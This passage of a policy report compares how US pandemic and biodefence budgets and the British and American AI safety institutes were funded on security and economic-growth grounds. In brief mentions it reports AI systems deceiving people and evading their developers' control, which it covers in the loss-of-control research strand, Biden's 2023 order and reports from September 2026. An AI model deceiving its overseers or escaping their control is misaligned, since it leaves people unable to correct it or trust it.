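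The Denver result is weak evidence of what people think of pandemic research, since opponents may have disliked the tax. The larger lesson about lobbying is also uncertain, because the group worked on the 2021 bill for only a few months, while AARP has spent decades building its membership.

### Preparedness budgets in 2026

The regular budget has continued without the extra billions. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), BARDA's parent agency, pays for most of the federal stock of emergency vaccines, drugs and supplies. These are its main lines for that work, in millions of dollars, from ASPR (2026) and ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*:

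| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | President's request, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 1,015 | 1,050 | 654 |
| Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against weapons | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | 938 |
| Pandemic influenza | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Pandemic preparedness and biodefence | 10 | 10 | 327 |

A $317 million rise in the last line would offset most of the cut to BARDA, and the five lines together would fall by about 8%. This figure is approximate because ASPR did not adjust the table for work that moved from one line to another. The request would also abolish the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 volunteers, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 Presidents Budget Request Highlights*.

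All these sums are far below what the government says it needs. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry group whose members stood to win the contracts, asked Congress for $4.4 billion across the first four lines. It printed its request beside the figures from the federal agencies' multi-year budget, which come to almost $14 billion, more than three times as much. The group presumably asked for less because it thought Congress would ignore anything higher.

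The agencies repeated the exercise in July 2026 and put the need at $53.3 billion over three years, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat, CIDRAP reported. That is $17.8 billion a year, almost exactly the yearly rate of Biden's 2022 request. The match is partly a coincidence, since the 2022 request also covered foreign aid and the general work of health departments. Still, the change of president has done little to narrow the gap between what officials recommend and what Congress provides.

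The House bill for 2027 reverses the pattern of 2021. The Republican majority's summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), lists $105 million more for emergency vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures. The Democrats' summary, *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies* (House Appropriations Committee Democrats), lists a $1 billion cut to the CDC. Most of that comes from HIV prevention, and another $160 million comes from ending a grant that states use for preventive health. BioShield and the stockpile gain money, as R&D World reported, while hospital preparedness loses most of its funding. Some everyday work still gets more money, including an extra $45 million to modernise public health data.

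In 2021, Democratic negotiators protected funding for general public health more than funding for pandemic preparedness. In 2026, House Republicans cut general public health and raised funding for the parts of preparedness that most resemble defence. Which part keeps its funding seems to depend a good deal on who writes the bill.

Permanent funding for everyday health has also been cut. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 promised $2 billion a year for a Prevention and Public Health Fund, outside the normal appropriations process. Later laws reduced this to $1.5 billion for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. The president's 2026 budget proposed abolishing the fund, but Congress kept it and directed nearly all of the money to the CDC. Advocates who won mandatory funding for pandemics, as the White House tried to in 2022, could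 expect later Congresses to try to cut it too.

The final amounts for 2027 are still undecided. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its version of the health bill until 16 November.

### How members argue for it now

On 24 November 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican and a doctor, introduced a bill to renew the main federal preparedness programmes. *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows that they gave different reasons for it. Trahan mentioned measles, flu, hospitals and local health departments. Dunn mentioned Ebola, Iran's nuclear ambitions and a suspected plague incident in Russia, and called biodefence critical to national security. Neither mentioned human extinction. Supporters don't have to agree on why the bill matters, which is useful when it needs votes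 from both parties.

The jobs argument has survived as a case for domestic manufacturing. House appropriators would bar the national stockpile from buying supplies from China, and they present this as support for American manufacturers. They also want $65 million more for domestic production of critical medicines. Peters made a related case at Brookings, starting with the drug shortages hospitals faced before COVID-19. Some hospitals met weekly to decide how to treat patients when a drug ran out, and many of the ingredients came from China or India. About six months before the pandemic began, Peters's committee had warned that this dependence would be dangerous in such an event.

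A reliable supply of ordinary drugs is a co-benefit in the strict sense, because hospitals gain from it every week. It is also more closely tied to the measure than the jobs were in 2021, since the factory that ends the shortage would also be needed in an emergency. A reliable supply helps less against a new virus for which no drug exists.

ASPR itself is more direct about rare events. Its *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026) describes the work of the federal body that coordinates emergency vaccines and drugs as preparing for "highly unlikely events", and explains that officials prioritize threats by the risk each poses to national security.

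The authorities that Trahan and Dunn want to renew expired in 2023, and their bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Congress has meanwhile funded BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile every year.

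## Biodefence money won on national security grounds since 2001

Neal Dunn was repeating the argument that created most of these programmes when he called biodefence critical to national security. Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, and five people died. Federal spending on civilian biodefence, which protects the public rather than troops from biological attack, rose from about $414 million in the fiscal year that ended that September to about $7.6 billion in 2005. Much of the rise was at HHS, the federal health department, which reported biodefence funding of $294 million in 2001 and $4.1 billion in 2005.

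Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, added up the money for what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They separated programmes that deal only with biological attack from those that also serve other purposes. Their figures, in millions of dollars, combine the first five years:

| Fiscal year | Several purposes | Biodefence only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
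| 2001–05 | 18,018 | 6,355 | 24,373 |
| 2006 | 5,169 | 671 | 5,840 |
| 2007 | 4,840 | 646 | 5,486 |
| 2008 | 4,841 | 615 | 5,455 |
| 2009 | 5,392 | 2,783 | 8,176 |
| 2010 | 5,219 | 435 | 5,654 |
| 2011 | 5,176 | 558 | 5,734 |
| 2012 | 5,081 | 478 | 5,560 |
| 2013 (estimate) | 5,340 | 517 | 5,857 |
| 2014 (request) | 5,858 | 835 | 6,693 |

The jump in 2009 came from a single payment into Project BioShield. Excluding that payment, spending stayed between about $5.5 billion and $6 billion a year from 2006 to 2013. Inflation reduced the real value of this spending by roughly 15% over that time, but spending never fell back towards the 2001 level.

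The COVID-19 pandemic, which was far deadlier and still under way in 2021, produced no such budget that year. The security argument may be one reason for the difference, but the circumstances also differed. In 2001 Americans feared another attack within weeks, and the first large sum came in a bioterrorism appropriation, whereas the money proposed in 2021 was one item in a bill that negotiators were trying to halve. Congress then passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* (Sharfstein and Lurie, 2023). There is no way to tell how much of that support was due to the security argument and how much to fear of another attack.

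### What Project BioShield was built to buy

A treatment for inhaled anthrax has almost no customers unless there is an attack, so drug companies had little reason to develop one. Project BioShield, which President Bush signed into law in July 2004, made the government the customer. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years and released it in 2004, 2005 and 2009. A company could therefore begin years of work knowing that the money to buy the product already existed. Advocates of pandemic preparedness have wanted a similar arrangement since then.

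The Department of Homeland Security decided which threats qualified. SARS, a new coronavirus, had killed nearly 800 people worldwide the year before, but Sharfstein and Lurie point out that the law still focused on things a terrorist might use, such as smallpox, anthrax, botulinum toxin and nuclear radiation. Natural pandemics received substantial funding only after bird flu made headlines in 2005. A 2006 law created BARDA to deal with both kinds of threat.

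BARDA's contracts for anthrax, botulism, smallpox, radiological, nuclear and chemical threats totalled more than $2 billion by the time *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, a study of drugs as instruments of security policy, was published. The national stockpile had gained 11 new products. Most of them have no use in an ordinary year. One smallpox vaccine was an exception because it also protects against mpox, and hundreds of thousands of Americans received it during the 2022 outbreak.

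The ten-year fund ended in 2013. Congress authorised $2.8 billion for the next five years, or $560 million a year, but the president's first request under the new law was $250 million. BioShield has depended on yearly appropriations since then and has been fairly well funded, receiving $850 million in 2026.

### The promise to ordinary public health

Health officials said from the start that bioterrorism money would also have everyday benefits. *Investment in bioterror refueling public health*, an article reporting remarks by CDC director Julie Gerberding, describes the beauty of the investment as its "multifactorial benefit". This was co-benefit framing in reverse, since preparing for a rare attack was the main argument for the money and routine health was the added benefit.

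Some of the benefit arrived quickly. The $2.9 billion that Congress appropriated in January 2002 included $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories. Many of the country's roughly 2,000 public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and arranged to work around the clock. The CDC also expanded its systems for tracking food poisoning. But the surge in state and local laboratory spending was brief, according to the same history.

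For *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (2003), Staiti, Katz and Hoadley visited 12 communities chosen to represent the country. They found stronger public health systems, better communication between agencies and more respect for health departments. The drawbacks they saw were modest, mainly staff moving to other work and some programmes starting late, although worries about smallpox vaccination grew during the visits.

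Sharfstein and Lurie describe a more lopsided result over the following years. Health departments got better at managing emergencies, but a preparedness office might have a closet full of expensive new computers while the rest of the department went through repeated budget cuts. After the 2008 financial crisis, states and localities cut tens of thousands of public health jobs, and the preparedness money did not replace them.

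That money was shrinking too. The president's 2014 budget request for the CDC's state and local preparedness programme was 30% below its 2002 funding, and the request for hospital preparedness was 46% below its 2006 level. These were among the programmes with the most obvious everyday uses, and their funding fell while total biodefence funding held steady.

### The smallpox vaccination campaign

On 13 December 2002 President Bush announced that the government would offer smallpox vaccine to civilian health workers, but said he had no information that an attack was imminent. Smallpox no longer existed in nature, but officials feared that Iraq or terrorists might have the virus. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), health workers understood the first of three phases to mean about 500,000 vaccinations in 30 days. The second phase would cover up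 to 10 million health workers, police and firefighters, and the third would cover any member of the public who insisted.

By the end of July 2004, 39,579 civilians had received the vaccine, about 8% of the first target. The armed forces, which could order people to take it, vaccinated more than 600,000.

The smallpox vaccination campaign began in January 2003 without a proper plan to compensate people injured by the vaccine, and Congress did not pass one until April. In late March, three people died of heart attacks within weeks of vaccination, and the number of volunteers collapsed. Later research found no more heart attacks than one would expect in such a group, but military doctors found a likely link between the vaccine and heart inflammation. A Senate committee eventually concluded that there was only weak evidence that Iraq had smallpox.

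In *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), the GAO, Congress's auditor, called it unprecedented to use civilian vaccination as a defence against bioterrorism. The CDC told the GAO that 50,000 vaccinated people might be enough after all, but gave no evidence for the lower number.

The smallpox campaign also set back work that was supposed to have wider uses. *Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts* (2003) describes a NACCHO survey in which 79% of 539 local health agencies said smallpox preparations had harmed their other bioterrorism work. About half said preparing for bioterrorism had detracted from other public health work, and some had delayed or cancelled programmes. A third, however, said it had helped, chiefly by improving relations with other local organisations. NACCHO was asking Congress for more money at the time, so it had a reason to publicise the damage, but it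 also published the favourable answers.

The CDC had estimated that smallpox vaccination would cost $10 to $15 a person. Two later studies of what health departments spent found averages of $204 and $265. Even at those prices, 39,579 vaccinations would cost about $10 million, while Congress was providing billions. Health departments seem to have been short of trained staff more than money, because a department with a handful of nurses can't run a childhood immunisation clinic and a smallpox clinic at the same time.

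Infection Control Today's *NACCHO official says unfunded smallpox vaccination program hurts readiness* reported a complaint by NACCHO's director, Patrick Libbey, that the country was losing the most important potential of bioterrorism funding, to help health departments prepare for many threats. The National Academies' *Review of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention’s Smallpox Vaccination Program* quotes an earlier expert committee's similar alarm that some of the money had moved from "multipurpose infrastructure building to single-agent preparedness".

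A monkeypox (now mpox) outbreak in 2003 was an unplanned test of whether smallpox work had wider uses. In May and June, pet prairie dogs spread the virus to people in six Midwestern states. Doctors had recently learned to recognise this family of viruses, trained vaccinators were available, and 30 people received smallpox vaccine to protect them. Officials thought the preparation had helped, though nobody studied this systematically. It still took 13 days for anyone to tell the CDC about the first cases.

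### Did biodefence harm public health?

Cohen, Gould and Sidel (2004), in *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness*, argued that these programmes had caused death, illness and waste "without evidence of benefit". They blamed the smallpox campaign for several deaths and saw no clear evidence that the threat had ever existed. They also noted that investigators had linked the 2001 anthrax to secret US military laboratories. If biodefence research had supplied the spores, expanding it could make another release more likely. Expansion could also undermine the treaties that ban biological weapons. They wanted public health to focus on the world's "real health needs".

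Later research on heart attacks has weakened the claim about deaths from the vaccine, although a military review found that several vaccinations, including smallpox, may have triggered the death of one 22-year-old reservist. The point about laboratories looks stronger than it did in 2004, because the FBI later concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent the letters. But a secret laboratory carries very different risks from a grant for a county's disease trackers, and Cohen and colleagues' objection to the laboratory is no reason to refuse the grant. The phrase "without evidence of benefit" is also hard to reconcile with what Staiti and colleagues saw in their 12 communities.

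The argument that the money was wasted is harder to settle. Food poisoning was killing an estimated 5,000 Americans a year, a thousand times as many as the anthrax letters had killed, so the same money could plausibly have saved more lives elsewhere. But that matters only if Congress would otherwise have spent it that way, and nothing suggests that it was about to give billions to food safety.

The *American Journal of Public Health*, which had published the critique, printed an exchange of letters about it the next year, titled *Bioterrorism preparedness: Potential threats remain* (Rumm, Cohen and colleagues, 2005). In a fuller answer, Sharfstein and Lurie (2023) deny that funding preparedness directly harmed the rest of public health. They say the mistake was to assume that health departments already had the staff, laboratories and data systems that emergency plans depend on. Lurie had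 run the federal preparedness office under President Obama and so had a stake in that verdict, but she and Sharfstein judge the results harshly.

The US response to COVID-19 had both successes and failures. Powers from the 2006 preparedness law let the government pay several companies to develop vaccines at once, and the search for better flu vaccines had already advanced the mRNA technology that two of those companies used. But the CDC struggled to produce a working test, and health departments with old data systems couldn't tell where the virus was spreading. The successes came more from later work on natural pandemics than from the original work on potential terrorist weapons.

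### How the accounts decide what counts

Sell and Watson classed $64.9 billion (82%) of the $78.8 billion spent or requested from 2001 to 2014 as funding for programmes with several purposes. The other $13.9 billion was for biodefence alone, and about 40% of that was for BioShield. On these figures, the promise of wider benefits looks largely fulfilled.

The figures classify programmes by purpose and don't measure what they achieved. Sell and Watson included a programme if biodefence was a significant goal, even a secondary one, and generally counted its whole budget. They left out general disaster programmes that did not mention biodefence, funding only for pandemic flu, and equipment useful only to soldiers. "Several purposes" could cover basic research on infectious disease, but also military teams that respond to nuclear, chemical and biological attacks and do little for a county's vaccination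 clinic.

The same method hides most of the spending on the smallpox campaign, showing only $100 million in extra federal money and a compensation fund. When a nurse paid from a general preparedness grant spent three months planning smallpox clinics, the accounts still recorded the grant as multipurpose.

Other analysts counted different spending as biodefence. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2009 Federal Funding for Bioweapons Prevention and Defense* (2008) counted $57 billion from 2001 to 2009, compared with Sell and Watson's $49 billion. Most of the gap comes from the Defense Department's share, which the Center put at $11.9 billion and Sell and Watson at $4.8 billion. The Center's figure for the Commerce Department was lower than theirs, at $27 million compared with about $670 million.

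The series later widened from biodefence to "health security", which also covers chemical, nuclear and natural threats. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimated 2017 funding at $12.9 billion. More than half was for general preparedness and prevention, about 20% for radiological and nuclear threats, 13% for bioterrorism and 10% for pandemic flu and emerging diseases. Funding was due to fall by almost $800 million that year. *Federal funding for health security in FY2019* (Watson, 2018) extended the series to 2019.

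Watson and Watson complained that the government kept no count of its own biodefence funding. Congress then ordered one. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) put the 2023 request at about $11 billion across 16 departments and agencies, with 59% of it for health. Three years later, a think-tank report used a baseline of $30.3 billion. Spending almost certainly did not triple in between, so anyone quoting either total should say whose definition it uses.

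### China and the DNA trade

The $30.3 billion figure comes from *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in February 2026. Paul Friedrichs, one of its authors, was the first head of the White House pandemic office that Congress created in 2022. *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats* calculates that the president's 2026 request would cut the total by $3.4 billion, or 11%, and argues that this understates the damage because it leaves out cuts to the wider public health and research system. It adds that every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but Congress has never fully funded one.

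They argue for spending partly on the grounds that China leads the United States in 66 of 74 key areas of technology. In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, made competition with China its main argument. It warned that China was pulling ahead in biotechnology and asked for at least $15 billion over five years, mostly to build up American industry and research. Factories that make medicines by fermentation might be useful in a pandemic, but pandemic preparedness was not the main reason to build them.

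The commission included some biosecurity measures in the same package. It proposed a single body in the Commerce Department, and Friedrichs and colleagues want that body to monitor laboratories, collect accident reports and train safety staff. Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, told a House subcommittee that the commission also called biological data a strategic resource that the government should invest in. The commission supported security controls on the small share of this data that could help someone misuse AI to design a pathogen.

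Congress has acted on part of the argument about China. The defence policy act that became law in December 2025 restricts federal contracts with biotechnology companies tied to China and other adversaries. The restriction protects American supply chains and data, but does little to stop someone making a virus.

Screening DNA orders is aimed directly at that danger. Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, some of which check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. In December 2025 Pannu was still asking Congress for a law on gene synthesis. Two months later Friedrichs and colleagues reported that the Trump administration had dropped a requirement for sellers to track purchasers, and said they wanted every institution subject to US law or funding to buy only from companies that screen. Such a rule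 would cost the government very little, so a budget ceiling probably doesn't explain its slow progress.

### Which threats the money favoured

Only 2% of biodefence funding from 2001 to 2007 was for preventing other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons, according to FAS's *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*. Most of the rest paid for ways to detect an attack or limit its harm.

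Detection funding went mostly towards finding agents already on a list. BioWatch, a network that samples the air in several cities for particular biological agents, cost about $660 million from 2007 to 2013. It would not detect a flu strain that jumps from birds to people or a new virus designed to be unlike anything on the list. Friedrichs and colleagues say the system was last updated in 2011. They propose replacing it with a CDC programme that combines sewage testing, traveller sampling and metagenomic sequencing.

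Official plans have already moved away from the list. In July 2026 ASPR (2026) attributed about 65% of the estimated need for emergency drugs, vaccines and related products to emerging diseases and to technologies that work against many threats. Pandemic flu was the largest single threat. (The plan measures its $33.5 billion shortfall over five years, not the three that CIDRAP reported, which would bring the total need down from about $18 billion a year to about $11 billion.)

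Appropriations have shifted less. BioShield still gets nearly three times as much as the pandemic influenza budget line, although BARDA's larger budget covers both deliberate and natural threats.

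## AI safety funded as security and economic growth

Governments have also justified spending on AI safety on national security grounds. In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced AI models. By June 2025 both had dropped "safety" from the name, and ministers were presenting the work as a matter of security and economic growth.

A change like that could easily push out the research that matters most for preventing an existential catastrophe. An agency concerned only with what criminals and hostile states might do with AI could drop research on alignment, which is meant to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It could also drop research on loss of control, which covers whether a system could escape human oversight and how anyone would notice.

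### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute began as something close to a growth project. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on large AI models, mainly so that Britain could compete in the technology and adopt it safely. Over the summer the taskforce turned towards extreme risks under its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, and in November Sunak relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute. SC Magazine UK's *More Than a Name* quotes the institute's original purpose of testing new types of AI "so that we understand what each new model is capable ...". The founding announcement covered risks ranging from biased software to humanity losing control of AI completely.

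Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the official reasons. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Ministers also promised that greater public confidence in AI would speed its adoption and leave people with more money.

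The institute would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called this a significant departure from the 2023 mandate. But Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start.

Kyle was broadly right about loss of control. The February announcement gave no example of it, but ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not safely ignore them. He added that his department would deal with bias through other programmes, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million from government, companies and charities. That October a minister listed "risks from autonomous systems"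 among the institute's subjects, in an answer reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In June 2026 another minister told the House of Lords that the government was supporting the institute's alignment work "in particular", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

The clearest evidence is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which the institute's directors sent to the new prime minister on 29 November 2026. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof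 that the methods would work on more powerful systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of advanced AI. Kyle described the partnership as a way to assess what AI could do in sensitive areas of science. Both could be true, since assessing what a model can do also teaches the ministry how to use it.

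### What the British institute received

The institute's funding did not rise at first under its new name. It had £66 million for the financial year 2025/26, and DSIT, the science department, then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, a 9% cut in cash terms followed by a freeze. The institute had just taken on extra work on crime. DSIT's plan gives only one total for the institute, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to alignment and how much to fraud.

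The government counted this £240 million, £60 million a year for four years, as part of its £2 billion plan for growth through AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the same plan included up to £500 million for a new Sovereign AI Unit. Ministers also presented the institute's £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered researchers up to £200,000 per project, as a way to protect national security, raise public confidence and increase the use of AI, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

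A large increase came only in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. The Treasury did not say how many years this would cover. If the money lasts until 2029/30, it could raise the budget by about half. The Treasury argued that Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats.

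Five weeks later, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham warned of AI that could improve itself without human direction. He made human control the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20. The government had therefore justified the funding increase on grounds of growth and security before it openly cited the risk of losing control of AI.

### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

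The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. The institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order named three abilities that would make an AI model especially dangerous: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control through deception.

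President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list keeps the first two abilities in Biden's order in substance but drops the evasion of human control. Lutnick asked the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in AI from America's adversaries. He also gave it tasks that have little to do with safety, such as tracking international competition in AI and guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

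The work on misuse clearly continued. A taskforce that tests AI for national security risks, set up under the institute's old name, had grown to more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the change on the group's behalf as a continuation of the institute's core mission. That seems fair for weapons and hacking, but there is no such evidence for loss of control, and outsiders can't check because the centre has since stopped publishing its research.

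The money hardly changed either:

| Period | Body | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2023 | UK taskforce | £100m to start |
| 2025/26 | UK institute | £66m |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | UK institute | £60m a year |
| October 2026 | UK institute | £120m extra, period not stated |
| 2024 | US institute | $10m |
| 2025 | US institute, then CAISI | No new amount, under a full-year stopgap law |
| 2026 | CAISI | Up to $10m |
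| 2027 | CAISI | $28m requested |

The 2026 wording, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, reserves at least $55 million for NIST's AI research. Up to $10 million of that is for the centre, with no guaranteed minimum.

Safety advocates adopted the administration's language when they asked for more money. In April 2026, ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations urged House appropriators to increase the centre's funding so that the United States could keep its edge in AI. One signatory was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the charity that organised a well-known public statement on extinction in 2023. The letter briefly mentions protecting the public from harm but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

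The White House had already taken a similar approach. In June 2026, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) set out the president's request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, and linked it to "America's technological and marketplace dominance" as well as to tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. The increase was an exception, because the same request would cut NIST as a whole by 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. The House draft gives NIST's laboratories $725 million, down from $844 million in 2026, so any increase for the centre would have to come out of other work.

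A House committee has also voted to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise funding for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Appropriators would still have to provide the money.

Trump's other main move on testing in the second half of 2026 cost the government almost nothing. In September, after alarming reports of AI systems evading their developers' control, he asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. On the 29th, he also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the *Fact Sheet* (The White House, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology companies signed a separate accord the same day.

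The centre then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November its budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and it still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had begun reporting informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials would soften its findings to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money. The administration had not said how it would check whether companies kept to the pact.

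### Three smaller programmes

Other public bodies have offered money for AI safety with a mixture of reasons, and the results were mixed too.

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million for research on "safe learning-enabled systems", with part of the money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on catastrophic risks. NSF reasoned that AI was entering high-stakes settings, so engineers needed systems that could cope with extreme events and ways to spot unsafe behaviour. That rationale applies to both self-driving cars and dangerously capable future models. NSF awarded $10.9 million that October. But the offer was a one-off call for proposals with a final deadline in January 2024, and any successor would have to compete for a shrinking budget. The president asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by nearly 55% for 2027, and the House bill would cut it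 by 20%, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026).

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term research, committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme meant to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. Experts first build a mathematical model of something like a power grid and specify what counts as safe. The AI then proposes a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the plan meets the specification, and a much simpler program checks the proof. The proof guarantees safety only to the extent that the experts' model of the grid is accurate. ARIA justified the programme both by the danger of uncontrolled AI and by the value of using AI in industries that can't tolerate failure. As with sewage testing, the same tool provides both the protection and the everyday benefit.

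ARIA's funding of the programme does not guarantee a successor. The agency's overall budget will rise from £220 million a year to £400 million by 2029/30, according to the UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. To illustrate the increase, ministers cited robots that might help care for adults who need support.

California's programme, CalCompute, received no money when it became law. It would be a public computing cluster for researchers and small companies that can't afford the hardware used by the largest AI firms. Legislators first included it in a bill requiring developers of the most powerful models to guard against catastrophic harm, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. They included it again in a milder transparency bill, which he signed a year later. The law calls for a group of experts to plan the cluster, with the stated purpose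 of making AI safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable, but that part takes effect only once the legislature appropriates money for it. The duties on companies needed no appropriation. The cluster's everyday benefits may have helped a safety law pass, but they did not secure funding for the cluster.

### Why AI differs from pandemics

Companies already have reasons to pay for some AI safety. A firm whose model invents facts or deletes customers' files will lose business, so it spends its own money on making the model reliable. Anthrax treatments, by contrast, had almost no market before Project BioShield.

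Companies would do some of this work anyway, which shrinks the co-benefit that a government can claim for a programme in a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a government spends £50 million on making AI more reliable and businesses gain £60 million. If they would have gained £45 million of that without the programme, its everyday benefit is £15 million, and a lower risk of catastrophe must justify the other £35 million of spending. Public money adds most where a company has little to gain, such as independent testing, research that would help its rivals, or preventing harm to people who aren't its customers. Customers are also least likely to notice the benefits of this kind of work.

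Some companies want the government involved. ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. A firm may value an outside check that its customers trust, and may also prefer voluntary tests to binding rules.

A second difficulty is that security arguments can favour speed as well as caution. A more capable American AI model might increase the danger of losing control of AI, particularly if China responds by hurrying, whereas a faster vaccine in one country doesn't make a pandemic more likely in another. Lutnick gave the same small centre the jobs of finding dangerous capabilities and promoting American dominance. A government that funds the centre to stay ahead has little reason to welcome a finding that the leading American model should be delayed. Some people still see no conflict, since a country with a comfortable lead can slow down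 for safety without falling behind.

The economic argument can just as easily be used against AI safety work. In February 2025 Kyle wrote that Britain could not seize the opportunity of AI without reducing its risks. Four months later Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". Both men wanted growth from AI, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions about safety. Sewage testing isn't open to Lutnick's objection because it doesn't delay anyone's product.

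A government that mainly wants growth can also fund it directly. In July 2026 the United States pledged $5 billion to increase the use of AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), which is 500 times the centre's yearly budget.

AI is easier to move between policy areas than pandemics are. It had no established home in government, so advocates could place it in whichever area was most favourable, which Schiff and two co-authors call "subsystem shopping". They found that this helped some early AI laws win support from both parties in state legislatures. It became harder as AI became tied to issues already associated with one party and lobbying became better organised. Their cases are state regulations from 2019 to 2022, so they are only a rough guide to national budgets. Still, the two institutes' moves from safety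 to security look like the same tactic.

### Advice for governments that aren't interested

At the Paris AI summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Later that year, Jess Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* suggested how advocates should respond. Whittlestone advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks.

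One approach is to make governments more interested, either by giving decision-makers better arguments or by raising public concern. Another is to accept their level of interest and look for policies that reduce the risks from AI while also serving something else the government wants. Whittlestone gives three examples:

- Use AI to develop defences, such as vaccines that would also work against a pathogen designed with AI. This should appeal to ministers who want innovation.
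- Improve the government's own ability to monitor AI, as the British institute does. Ministers could use the same knowledge to spot promising technologies or foreign threats.
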